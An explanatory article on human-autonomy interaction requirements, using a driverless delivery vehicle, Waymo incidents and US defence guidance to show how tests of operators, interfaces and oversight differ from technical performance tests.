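# Human-autonomy interaction requirements and how autonomous systems are tested against them

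## Autonomous systems, the people around them and the idea of qualification

Human-autonomy interaction requirements are written rules for how an autonomous system and the people who direct it, work beside it or take over from it must interact. Engineers, regulators and armed forces use them alongside ordinary performance requirements to decide whether a driverless car, drone, warehouse robot, weapon or software agent is fit for use. A typical requirement might be that a remote operator can work out within a minute why a vehicle has stopped. Testing the vehicle alone cannot show whether this requirement is met, because the result depends partly on the operator.

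### Autonomy and AI

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, without continuous human control. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, defines autonomy as a combination of self-directedness, which lets the system achieve goals, and self-sufficiency, which lets it operate independently. The manual covers only military systems that act physically, but the definition applies equally well to a program that works through a task on a computer.

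Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of doing that task. A vehicle whose programmers wrote every driving rule by hand, without machine learning, would still count as autonomous. An image classifier that labels scans for a radiologist uses AI but controls nothing. The difference matters to testers because they can measure an AI component by itself, for example by how often vision software recognises a stop sign, but they have to judge an autonomous system as it performs its task in its surroundings, with the people around it. The Department of Defense compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then in flight as part of the whole aircraft.

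Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) separates the level of autonomy, meaning how far the system manages without a person, from its scope, meaning how much the system can do. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its cleaning around the household's day has more scope than one that only crosses the room and avoids furniture. Widening the scope can lower the level, because a longer list of tasks may include some that the machine cannot finish alone. The paper's scale of levels, adapted from a standard for road vehicles, is largely a list of duties for the human. Under "partial autonomy" the operator must watch and be ready to step in at once. Under "conditional autonomy" the operator may look away but must respond to a request. Under "high autonomy" the operator may leave the system alone,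 for instance within a certain area.

### A delivery vehicle meets a road crew

In an example adapted from the Defense Department's guidebook, a driverless vehicle delivers parcels across a town with nobody aboard, and nobody oversees it on clear roads. It comes to a street where a crew has dug up one half and a flagger, a worker with a sign, is letting traffic through the remaining lane one direction at a time. The vehicle detects the crew, pulls over, stops and signals to a control room. A remote operator looks at the camera pictures and guides it through the roadworks. It then drives on by itself.

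The operator could guide the vehicle as a remote driver or as a remote assistant. A remote driver steers the vehicle from the control room, which makes the episode a handover, a transfer of control from the system to a person. A remote assistant only sends information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Even one word of advice can decide what the vehicle does next, so assisting is not necessarily a lighter responsibility than driving.

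An operator is the person who directs, supervises or takes over from an autonomous system, on the spot or remotely. *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) distinguishes operators from supervisors, mechanics, peers and bystanders, and the Department of Defense adds programmers, commanders, allies and testers. For the delivery vehicle, the maintainer is the technician who cleans the cameras at the depot. The fleet manager who decides whether vehicles go out in snow has a role like that of a military commander. A warehouse worker who loads parcels while the vehicle sorts and positions them is a teammate. The flagger is a bystander who has no training with the vehicle and no choice about dealing with it, but the manoeuvre depends on her sign.

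The people around an autonomous vehicle need different information from it. A technician needs to know which sensor reported a fault. A flagger, who gets no help from the operator's display however good it is, needs to know whether the vehicle has registered her sign before she turns her back on it.

Engineers describe a person's role in a system's decisions by its relation to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which the system observes, decides and acts. With a person *in the loop*, the system recommends and the person approves or rejects each decision. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts on its own while the person monitors it and can intervene, as when one operator watches a floor of warehouse robots and can shut them down. With people *out of the loop*, nobody takes part while the system runs. Under US policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage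 targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator on the loop can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected.

These labels describe how a system is operating at a given moment more than the system itself. The delivery vehicle drives on the open road with people out of the loop, waits for a person's decision at the roadworks, and then continues on its own. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to examine the system with and without people, during the transitions between the two, and when the design relies on a human intervention that doesn't happen.

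Human-autonomy interaction is the exchange of information and commands between people and an autonomous system. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "human-autonomy teaming" for a partnership in which people and systems share tasks, roles and workload (the demand on a person's limited attention and effort), maintain situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what comes next) and coordinate their actions. A single call between a vehicle and its control room about a road crew is interaction. A pilot and an uncrewed aircraft are a team when they search an area together and each decides where to search based on what the other has found. Teaming always involves interaction, but much interaction is not teaming, and a test that suits one can miss most of what matters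 in the other.

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, which testers can measure more objectively. Trust can easily fail to match trustworthiness. For example, an operator may approve every request from an untrustworthy vehicle, or double-check every move of a trustworthy one.

### From a written requirement to permission to operate

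A requirement is a statement of what must be true of a system in use. Suppose the delivery company writes that when a vehicle calls from roadworks, a remote operator shall give it a correct instruction within 60 seconds (an invented figure). A test gathers evidence on whether the system meets the requirement. The company builds mock roadworks, has its ordinary operators answer the calls, and records the times and the instructions. Evaluation means judging what the records show. If the day shift met the limit comfortably and the night shift missed it, the average might still look fine, so whoever evaluates the results has to notice the night shift's failure.

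That judgement involves both verification and validation. Verification means checking how well the system meets the requirement as written. Validation means checking whether it meets the need behind the requirement, in the most realistic environment that testers can arrange. A time of sixty seconds could pass verification but fail validation if the traffic behind the vehicle backs up across a junction in forty seconds.

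Good results support a claim of competency, which is the demonstrated ability to do a stated task, under stated conditions, to a stated standard. For the delivery vehicle, the task might be passing single-lane roadworks, and the conditions might be daylight, town streets and a remote operator on duty. If a condition changes, the claim no longer holds until someone tests the vehicle again. Qualification is the process of gathering and judging evidence that a system is competent for a stated use. It usually produces an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them.

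A company may assess its own system up to this point, but certification requires an independent body. Fisher and colleagues define certification as that body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and they call it a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Regulators rely on standards, which are documents in which experts give guidance on how to prove compliance. A licence is an authority's permission for its holder to carry out stated tasks under stated conditions. Some testers now use certificates and licences for people as a model. These are much older than those for machines, as craft guilds vouched for their members' skill from the twelfth century.

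California's rules for driverless vehicles illustrate the later steps. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver aboard, then without a driver, before it may apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, an assurance case about safety, that covers hardware, software and operations. Testing in stages offers a way around what Hobbs and colleagues call a "trust gap", in which people don't trust a system enough to test it properly and so lack the test results they would need to trust it.

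The mileage measures experience with the vehicle, while other parts of the rules concern people. Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training, and companies must respond to calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds. After granting a permit, the department can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require a person in the vehicle again. Under the earlier rules it could only suspend or revoke the permit, according to the California State Assembly's briefing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

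### When every part of the machine works

Even if the delivery vehicle at the roadworks has sensors, brakes, software and a radio link that all meet their specifications, things can still go wrong. For example, the call may reach a control room where everybody is busy.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also ask a person to confirm that choice. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. At a later city hearing, Waymo said the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to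 the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

A backlog can build up this way even when nobody makes a mistake. In a hypothetical case where staff can clear 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for an answer that takes seconds to give. Stopped cars can also delay one another. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so that freeing one might mean first moving another, which is hard to do if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

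Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction may be less clear than that. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, when its operation was smaller, and part of its remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about outages so they can proceed more decisively. In either case, a test of one car at one dark junction, with an assistant standing by, would probably have gone well.

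A prompt answer can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined a cause, so it is not known whether the assistant was careless, had a poor picture or misread the question. The car had stopped and sent the right question in this case, but it would be a mistake to blame human error for all of Austin's school-bus incidents, since Waymo had recalled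 the software of 3,067 cars a month earlier, after federal regulators opened an inquiry into them.

The interaction can also fail in subtler ways at the roadworks. The operator may assume that the vehicle will still obey the flagger's sign while it follows the operator's path, when it actually treats the path as an override. The screen may be full of data on the vehicle's health but have no clear view of the flagger. An operator who is also supervising a dozen other vehicles may approve the first plausible route. The picture may also be delayed. At 10 miles an hour, a half-second delay puts the vehicle more than two metres ahead of where the operator sees it, which matters next to a worker on foot. The flagger may step out to wave the vehicle back because they cannot tell that anyone is in charge. At the far end of the works, the operator may turn to the next call, believing that the vehicle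 has resumed driving, while it sits in the lane waiting for the operator to release it.

Outsiders can't easily find out how often such things happen. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote operators step in, and all of them refused to say, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. California now requires reports of "vehicle immobilizations", which the California State Assembly defines as cases where a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. That definition would seem to exclude a car that blocks the lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from a remote assistant and then drives off by itself.

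## How human-autonomy requirements differ from technical performance requirements

Testers can check a technical performance requirement without a person operating the machine or responding to it. Whether a human-autonomy requirement is met depends on what a person and the system do together. For a delivery vehicle, a limit on how far it rolls after braking is a technical requirement, while a requirement that its remote operator understand why it braked is a human-autonomy requirement.

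A requirement concerns human-autonomy interaction if the test result depends on somebody's perception, judgement or action in dealing with the system. Testing whether a vehicle detects a person standing in the road is therefore technical, because a padded dummy would do just as well. Spacecraft engineers use separate set-ups for the two kinds of requirement. In the hardware-in-the-loop tests that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a flight processor exchanges signals with a simulator and with the hardware that points the spacecraft, and nobody needs to take part. In human-in-the-loop tests, people use the interface so that designers can measure their awareness and workload and try out ways of passing authority between those people and the system.

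Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction when they collected requirements for teams of people and robots in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*. They excluded sources that dealt only with the performance of algorithms, and they argue that current requirements concentrate on technical correctness and neglect teamwork. Two of the researchers selected requirements independently and initially agreed 87% of the time. They disagreed mainly about whether a statement concerned teamwork or interaction in general, and whether it was a requirement or only background. Their distinction is based on what a requirement is about, while the definition above is based on how it is tested, so the two can classify the same requirement differently. For example, a rule that a robot must report its status is about teamwork, but a tester can check it with a data logger.

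### Four requirements for the delivery vehicle

The company that sends driverless vehicles through roadworks might write these four requirements (the figures are invented):

- (a) The vehicle detects an obstruction at 60 metres in 99% of trials.
- (b) The vehicle alerts the operator within one second of stopping.
- (c) A trained operator states correctly why the vehicle stopped, within 10 seconds, in 95% of cases.
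- (d) The vehicle calls for help at most twice an hour.

Testers can check the detection requirement without anyone in the control room. They put barriers and parked lorries on a track, drive the vehicle towards them and record the distance at which the software detects each one. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle 60 metres from an obstacle would hit it in about four and a half seconds.

If "alerts" means "displays an alert", the alert requirement is a technical performance requirement, even though it mentions the operator. Testers can check it without an operator present, using two synchronised clocks, one that logs when the wheels stop and one that logs when the alert appears on the console. If the company means that the operator must *notice* the alert within a second, that is a different requirement, and testers need an operator to check it.

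Testers can't check the explanation requirement without operators. They have to stage stops with various causes, show trained operators the usual display, ask them why the vehicle stopped, and compare their answers with the real causes.

Testers can check the limit on calls like a technical requirement, by counting calls over many hours of driving while a script gives the right answer in place of the operator. The limit of two calls an hour per vehicle, though, is based on what people can handle. If an operator looks after 12 vehicles and each call takes two minutes, two calls from each vehicle make 24 calls, or 48 minutes of work an hour. Three calls from each would take 72 minutes. With only six vehicles per operator, the company could allow four calls an hour from each for the same workload, without changing anything in the vehicle. But a limit for each vehicle wouldn't keep the control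 room from being overloaded if every vehicle called at once, as many of Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

### What changes when a person is part of the requirement

A vehicle can meet the detection requirement on its own, but meeting the explanation requirement depends on both the vehicle and its operator. Zacharias (2021), then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended in his presentation *Human-Autonomy Teaming* that testers treat the human-system team as the system under test.

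*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) uses a simulation to show how much the interaction between a human and an AI can matter. A drone scans a road for mines, a human or an AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear, one of them picks the route, and a ground vehicle drives it. The AI is fast but its performance varies a lot with the terrain, while the human is slower and steadier. Singh and Szajnfarber held technical performance constant and changed only how the two worked together. In one version, the human had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the AI could overrule the human when it was clearly more confident. In a third, each handled the terrain it was better at.

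These changes alone significantly altered the results. The results for the combinations did not simply fall between those for the AI alone and the human alone, so a tester could not have predicted them by measuring each separately and choosing a value in between. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines changed how some arrangements compared with others. The simulation is good evidence that the arrangement can matter, but because the "human" was a set of rules in a program, it is weak evidence about how real people would perform. One rule, for example, made the approver less demanding after each correct AI decision and 20% more demanding after the vehicle hit a mine.

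A human-autonomy requirement also holds only for certain people. Results from one vehicle apply fairly well to others with the same hardware and software, but operators differ, so 200 answers from one operator are poor evidence about the other 19 in the control room. The words "a trained operator" also exclude the manager who fills in during holidays, the police officer who calls the control room, and the flagger. The company can't train the flagger, so any requirement about her has to hold for someone it hasn't trained.

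Laws sometimes also set requirements for the people who use a system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), generally bars organisations that use remote biometric identification from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, which cannot be established by testing the matching software.

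Training, fatigue and familiarity also affect the result. Machines vary too, since cameras get dirty and batteries get cold, but a tester can clean the lens and repeat the trial. Repeating a trial with the same operator is harder because she remembers the earlier ones, and after three staged roadworks she will expect a fourth. She may also need eight seconds to explain a stop at the start of a shift and fifteen near the end. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to use measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. Zacharias wanted more training and teaming before tests, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how well operators work with a system they already know. However, a company risks preparing its test operators better than its ordinary staff.

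Improving a system's performance on a technical requirement can weaken its performance on a human one. In a passage quoted by the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which overseers become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over as the automation becomes more reliable. If the delivery vehicle improved from two calls an hour to two a month, it would easily meet the limit on calls, but its operators would have almost no practice when a call came. The contrast between people and machines is less sharp for systems that keep learning in service. The Department of Defense warns that test results for those systems are only a snapshot.

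Deciding what counts as a correct result can also be hard. In the detection trials, the tester puts out a barrier and measures the distance, so the tester knows the right answer in advance. But when the vehicle stops at the roadworks, it may log "no drivable path", while the operator may say that a flagger is holding the traffic and a passer-by may say that workers have dug up the street. All three descriptions are true, so the company has to decide which of them an operator must know to give the right instruction.

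An operator can even pass without understanding why the vehicle stopped. If 95% of the stops in the test are for roadworks, someone who answers "roadworks" every time without looking at the screen scores 95%. Testers can prevent this by staging rare causes more often than they occur in practice and scoring them separately. They also need to include cases in which the vehicle is wrong and the operator should disagree with it. Other oversight duties are even harder to score. Langer and colleagues point out that it is difficult to turn "understands the system's limitations" into a test, and that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once.

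Finally, evidence about people is less reliable after a software update. Detection results may also be out of date, but the company can rerun many of those trials in simulation overnight and score them as before. The explanation requirement is harder to retest because the results depend on what operators have learned about the vehicle. If operators have learned that a stop at a junction usually means a blocked camera, and an update makes the vehicle wait there for hesitant cyclists, they will often be wrong about why it stopped, even though the display hasn't changed and the engineers' automated tests all pass. An update can also reduce the combined accuracy of the operator and the machine while improving the machine's own accuracy.

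*Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), leaves open when an update should require recertification of the system, its operators or the combination, and when the operators need retraining. Evidence can also go out of date without an update. Langer and colleagues mention changes of personnel as a possible reason to test again. If half the control room staff resign, the detection results still hold, but the explanation results are based partly on people who no longer work there.

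### Can an assumption about people replace the human test?

An engineer might object that human-autonomy requirements are not a special kind of requirement, because each one is an interface specification plus an assumption about people. On this view, engineers can test the interface on the machine and write the assumption down.

The objection has a respectable basis in the theory of software requirements. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, an essay on the work of the software engineer Michael Jackson, defines a requirement as a statement about the world that the machine should help satisfy, generally together with other things and people. A specification is a statement that the machine must satisfy alone. An argument of this form connects them:

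specification + assumptions + properties of the world ⊨ requirement

The symbol ⊨ means that whenever everything on the left holds, the requirement on the right also holds. For the delivery vehicle, the specification might be that the console shows the cause of a stop within one second. The assumption might be that a trained operator who looks at the console states the cause correctly within another nine seconds, in 95% of cases. Together, the specification and the assumption imply the explanation requirement.

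The reasoning is valid, and separating the parts is useful because, if answers come too late, the company can see whether the console or the operator was slow. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly separates oversight measures that the provider builds into a system from those that the provider leaves to the organisation using it.

But assumptions about the world can be false. Van Lamsweerde's main example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically. When the driver presses the accelerator to set off, the engine speeds up and the controller releases the brake. On a hot day the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so the controller releases the brake even though the driver doesn't want to move. The controller has still met its specification. He also gives a real case, in which an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its braking logic may have depended on the assumption that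 a plane's wheels turn whenever it is moving along the runway, which is false when the plane is sliding on water. On the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the mistaken assumptions were about how pilots would react.

Assumptions about people need more testing than assumptions about engines or wheels. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about people "expectations", because they prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce. A company can write a procedure for its operators, but someone still has to test whether they follow it and whether it works.

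How people behave also depends on the machine they are using. Suppose the console shows the right cause in 98% of stops, and operators who see the right cause report it correctly 97% of the time. Multiplying the two gives just over 95%, enough to pass. In the other 2% of stops the console is wrong, and the operator has to check the camera picture to catch the error. If engineers improve the console so that it is wrong only once in a thousand stops, operators may stop checking. The company therefore can't measure how often operators catch errors with one design and assume the rate will hold for the next. To test that assumption, it has to watch operators use this console with this vehicle, which is the human-autonomy test that the objection was supposed to make unnecessary. Simulated operators can't replace real ones in this test, because a simulation like Singh and Szajnfarber's can be used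 to work out what follows from an assumption but not to test whether it is true.

So the objection is logically correct, but the work still has to be done. The objection also carries a practical risk, because an assumption may be listed and then never tested. Langer and colleagues describe how an auditor might use a checklist to assess human oversight, checking whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much. A company could satisfy every item while employing an overseer who never notices an error. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records whether they detect errors, step in when necessary and override bad decisions.

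Such studies are expensive because they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction and often several rounds of testing, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by studying people when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That seems to rely too much on checklists, because "There is a stop button" gives a clear result whether or not anyone would press the button in time. It would be safer to decide when to study people by how much harm could follow if the checklist's assumption about them were false.

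### Is any requirement purely technical?

The opposite objection is that all requirements are really about people. Pamela Zave, who developed this theory of requirements with Jackson, writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". *Terminology*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, summarises their definition of the environment as the part of the real world that is relevant to the project. For example, people want detection at 60 metres only so that the vehicle does not hit a road worker.

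People also choose the thresholds. At 99%, a vehicle that meets five obstructions a day will miss one at 60 metres about every 20 days. It may well detect that one at 40 metres and stop in time, but how many late detections are acceptable is a judgement that no sensor test can settle. The objection is right about all four requirements:

| Requirement | Does the test need an operator? | Where the threshold comes from |
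|---|---|---|
| Detects an obstruction at 60 m in 99% of trials | No | Stopping distance, and a judgement about acceptable risk |
| Alerts the operator within 1 s | No, if "alerts" means "displays an alert" | How long the operator can safely remain unaware |
| Operator states the cause within 10 s in 95% of cases | Yes | How soon traffic backs up, and how many wrong answers the company can tolerate |
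| Calls for help at most twice an hour | No | How many calls an operator can handle |

The distinction in the middle column still holds. Once somebody has settled on 60 metres and 99%, two test teams with similar tracks and obstructions should get similar results, whoever works in the control room. For the explanation requirement, they could expect similar results only if their operators were also similar. The distinction sorts requirements by the evidence they need, but it is a poor way to sort them by purpose. It also applies to software agents. Testers can count an agent's errors without anyone watching it, but they need human participants to find out whether people can supervise it.

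The limit on calls shows why both columns matter. If the company raises each operator's load from 12 vehicles to 20, every vehicle may still pass its test by calling no more than twice an hour, but each operator could face 40 calls and 80 minutes of work in an hour. The vehicle would pass verification while the requirement failed validation, and no further test of the vehicle would reveal the problem. One remedy is to write the reason next to the limit, such as "twice an hour, given 12 vehicles per operator and two-minute calls." Anyone who changes the staffing then knows to review the limit. Topcu and colleagues make the general point that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so whoever makes it has to state that context explicitly.

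### Beyond safety, usability and questionnaires

The Department of Defense states in its guidebook that checking safety, reliability and usability and giving operators a questionnaire is not enough for human-autonomy teaming. Many test teams would say that these steps already cover the human side.

According to the guidebook, human-autonomy requirements differ from technical performance requirements mainly because the members of a team depend on one another. A fault in one component can change what the person does, which changes what the system does next, and the error can spread. The system may also behave differently across scenarios, so an interaction that goes well in one may go badly in another. An operator's mental load can change greatly when the system becomes part of a larger operation. According to the guidebook, current methods rely on single-use test cases that don't measure how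 people and machines perform as partners, and even traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss too much. Armed forces also have no earlier generation of autonomous-system operators, or past battles with such systems, to learn from.

Most of this also applies to the delivery vehicle's control room, although a call about roadworks is interaction rather than teaming. A usability test might show that operators find the right button quickly. A questionnaire would record whether they like the console, but an operator who is confident and wrong about why the vehicle stopped might still rate it highly. Neither method would necessarily cover what happens when an operator takes one call while three others wait. For systems with a person on the loop, the guidebook recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively. The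 delivery company would need both its alert requirement and its explanation requirement to cover that.

The guidebook also describes a safety analysis done before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team of experts used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that maps who or what controls each part of an operation and looks for ways a control action could lead to harm. Although the aircraft had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some issues concerned the aircraft itself, such as inadequate protection against flying outside its limits. Others concerned how human and machine passed control to each other. The procedures for this were ambiguous in places, and the manoeuvre meant to make the switch to human control safe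 might not have been safe.

The Department of Defense describes its models and measures for testing human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature. It also warns that the methods assume predictable human responses, which people under stress may not give.

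## What the requirements ask for and how to write one that can be tested

Requirements for machines that work with people often start from three properties of a good teammate. *Observability* means others can see what the machine is doing, *predictability* means they can tell what it will do, and *directability* means they can change what it does.

The idea comes from studies of how people coordinate. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) observes that people who work together have to agree to do so, be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain the knowledge and assumptions they share. Drivers do this without talking. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on her hazard lights to warn others that they can no longer predict what she will do. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues,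 2014) made observability, predictability and directability the basis of a method for designing robots.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues define observability as showing others the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Klein and colleagues, who use the phrase "revealing status and intentions", give an example from aviation. When ice forms on one wing, automation can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is near its limit, and then take over late and unprepared. An observable system would show how much it was already compensating. The delivery vehicle at the roadworks would be more observable if its console displayed "waiting for flagger" as well as a speed of zero.

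A machine is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. Making a machine more capable can conflict with keeping it predictable. Klein and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts more may become harder to predict. If an update lets the delivery vehicle creep forward whenever it classifies the gap as safe, it may get through roadworks faster, but the flagger can no longer assume that a stopped vehicle will stay stopped.

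Directability covers commands and milder influences, such as suggestions or warnings. Klein and colleagues recommend "policies", which are limits on a machine's behaviour that people can change while it runs, without rewriting its code. For example, a fleet manager could use a policy to bar the vehicles from a street while children are leaving school.

Each property is meant to apply in both directions, so the machine should also be able to observe, predict and sometimes direct the person. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to check that the staff member had seen it, because the display could not show who had noticed. A control-room console has the same weakness if it displays an alert without registering whether the operator has looked at it.

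More of each property isn't always better, because exchanging signals takes time and attention. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. Adding alarms is the usual remedy, but Klein and colleagues say that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. This makes "The system shall be observable" a poor requirement, since it doesn't specify who needs to see what, and when.

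### Deriving requirements from the task

Coactive design derives interaction requirements from the task. The designer divides the task into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each step needs. For each step, the designer then judges how well the person and the machine could each perform it, and whether the other could help. Help is essential if one of them can't do the step alone, and optional if it just makes the work faster or more reliable. The designer chooses which kinds of help to support, and those choices determine the requirements.

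Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier robot, built by a researcher named Fong, that could steer around obstacles but couldn't reliably judge whether it could drive through them. A person could help with that judgement, which leads to three requirements:

- The person must be able to see the obstacle (observability).
- The robot must ask before it proceeds (predictability).
- The person's answer must change what the robot does (directability).

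Fong achieved the three properties with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. Much the same arrangement was used by the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a wrong answer. The properties let a person help but don't guarantee good help, so testers still have to measure the result.

Help can also create new needs. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to check whether each new feature changes what people and machine need from each other elsewhere in the system.

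They used the method in a virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The 26 qualifying teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Their team first automated the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of actions. This failed repeatedly, because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to. Next, the team played the sequence one step at a time, displaying each action in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 such sequences. Eight failed, and the team recovered every time.

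The team won the contest by 52 points to 39, but this is weak evidence for the method because the teams also differed in their software and operators, and the method's inventors were judging their own work. The repeated changes to the grasping sequence are more informative, because the robot and task stayed the same while the operator's ability to see and direct the robot improved, although this was still an account of development rather than a controlled experiment.

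### What existing requirements cover

Mavridou and colleagues extracted 361 existing requirements from 14 sources, which they selected from 72 candidates. The sources included standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization. They sorted the requirements into six categories and 21 subcategories. To check whether the categories still worked for other requirements, they collected another 448 from 19 other sources in six fields, including healthcare, defence and emergency response.

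| Category | What it covers | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Making status and data available | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and who may change it | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations, alerts and displays | 100 | 131 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and handling failures | 61 | 60 |
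| Team performance monitoring | Tracking how well people and robots are doing | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | Basic abilities and limits of each side | 76 | 104 |
| Total | | 361 | 448 |

All 448 requirements in the second collection fitted one of the six categories, and 412 also fitted a subcategory. Most of the other 36 concerned a robot's social presentation and ways to keep people engaged with it. Each category's share of the requirements was similar in both collections, which Mavridou and colleagues take as a sign that the shares reflect the field and not the choice of sources. However, the same team chose and sorted both collections by the same rules, so the two results are not fully independent. Requirements also differ considerably between fields. In industrial manufacturing, 39 of the 43 safety requirements were about the workspace, while 42% of the healthcare requirements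 were about communication and decision support.

Few requirements in either collection cover what the machine must know about the person. In the first, 35 requirements concern showing the robot's status to people. Only five concern the robot receiving information about people's status or priorities, and nine concern monitoring how people perform. These last two groups make up about 4% of the first collection, and the equivalent share of the second is about 6%.

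Mavridou and colleagues also interviewed five experts: two academics, two people from large robotics companies and one from a space agency. All five considered monitoring human performance essential but difficult. A machine can measure physical performance, but assessing what someone intends or understands is much harder. Monitoring would also have to detect boredom as well as overload, because people become less alert when they have too little to do. The experts questioned the assumption that control always passes from person to robot, since a robot may sometimes need to guide a person or briefly overrule one.

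The few requirements of this kind can also be vague. One reads, "The autonomous teammate shall monitor the actions and performance of the human teammate(s)." A console that records when the operator logs in and how many calls she answers might satisfy this requirement, even if the console cannot detect that she has stopped looking at the screen.

Requirements for failures and restarts are rare too. The second collection has one on recovering from failure, three on restarting and four on overriding or shutting down a robot. It has none on telling people that a problem is beyond a decision aid's ability. Mavridou and colleagues consider this a real gap. The counts alone don't show whether it is one, because one clear rule about an emergency stop may be enough, whereas a display may need twenty. But rarely used functions can be vital. In the hose task, the operator gave 99% of arm commands through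 an easy graphical control, yet three of the five runs would have failed without the awkward joint-by-joint control used for the other 1%.

### What official texts require

Official texts on human control are broad, partly because each has to cover many different systems. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, sets the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, provide transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reproduced this rule with comments. The feedback requirement concerns observability, and the requirement for procedures concerns directability.

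The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required "traceable" feedback, which the 2023 version changed to "transparent" feedback. The 2023 version also added that an interface can be made understandable by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. This addition is the easiest part of the rule to test, because a tester can stop a simulated mission, ask trained operators who has to act next, and count the correct answers. "Transparent" is harder to test because the rule does not specify what an operator should be able to learn from the feedback, or how quickly.

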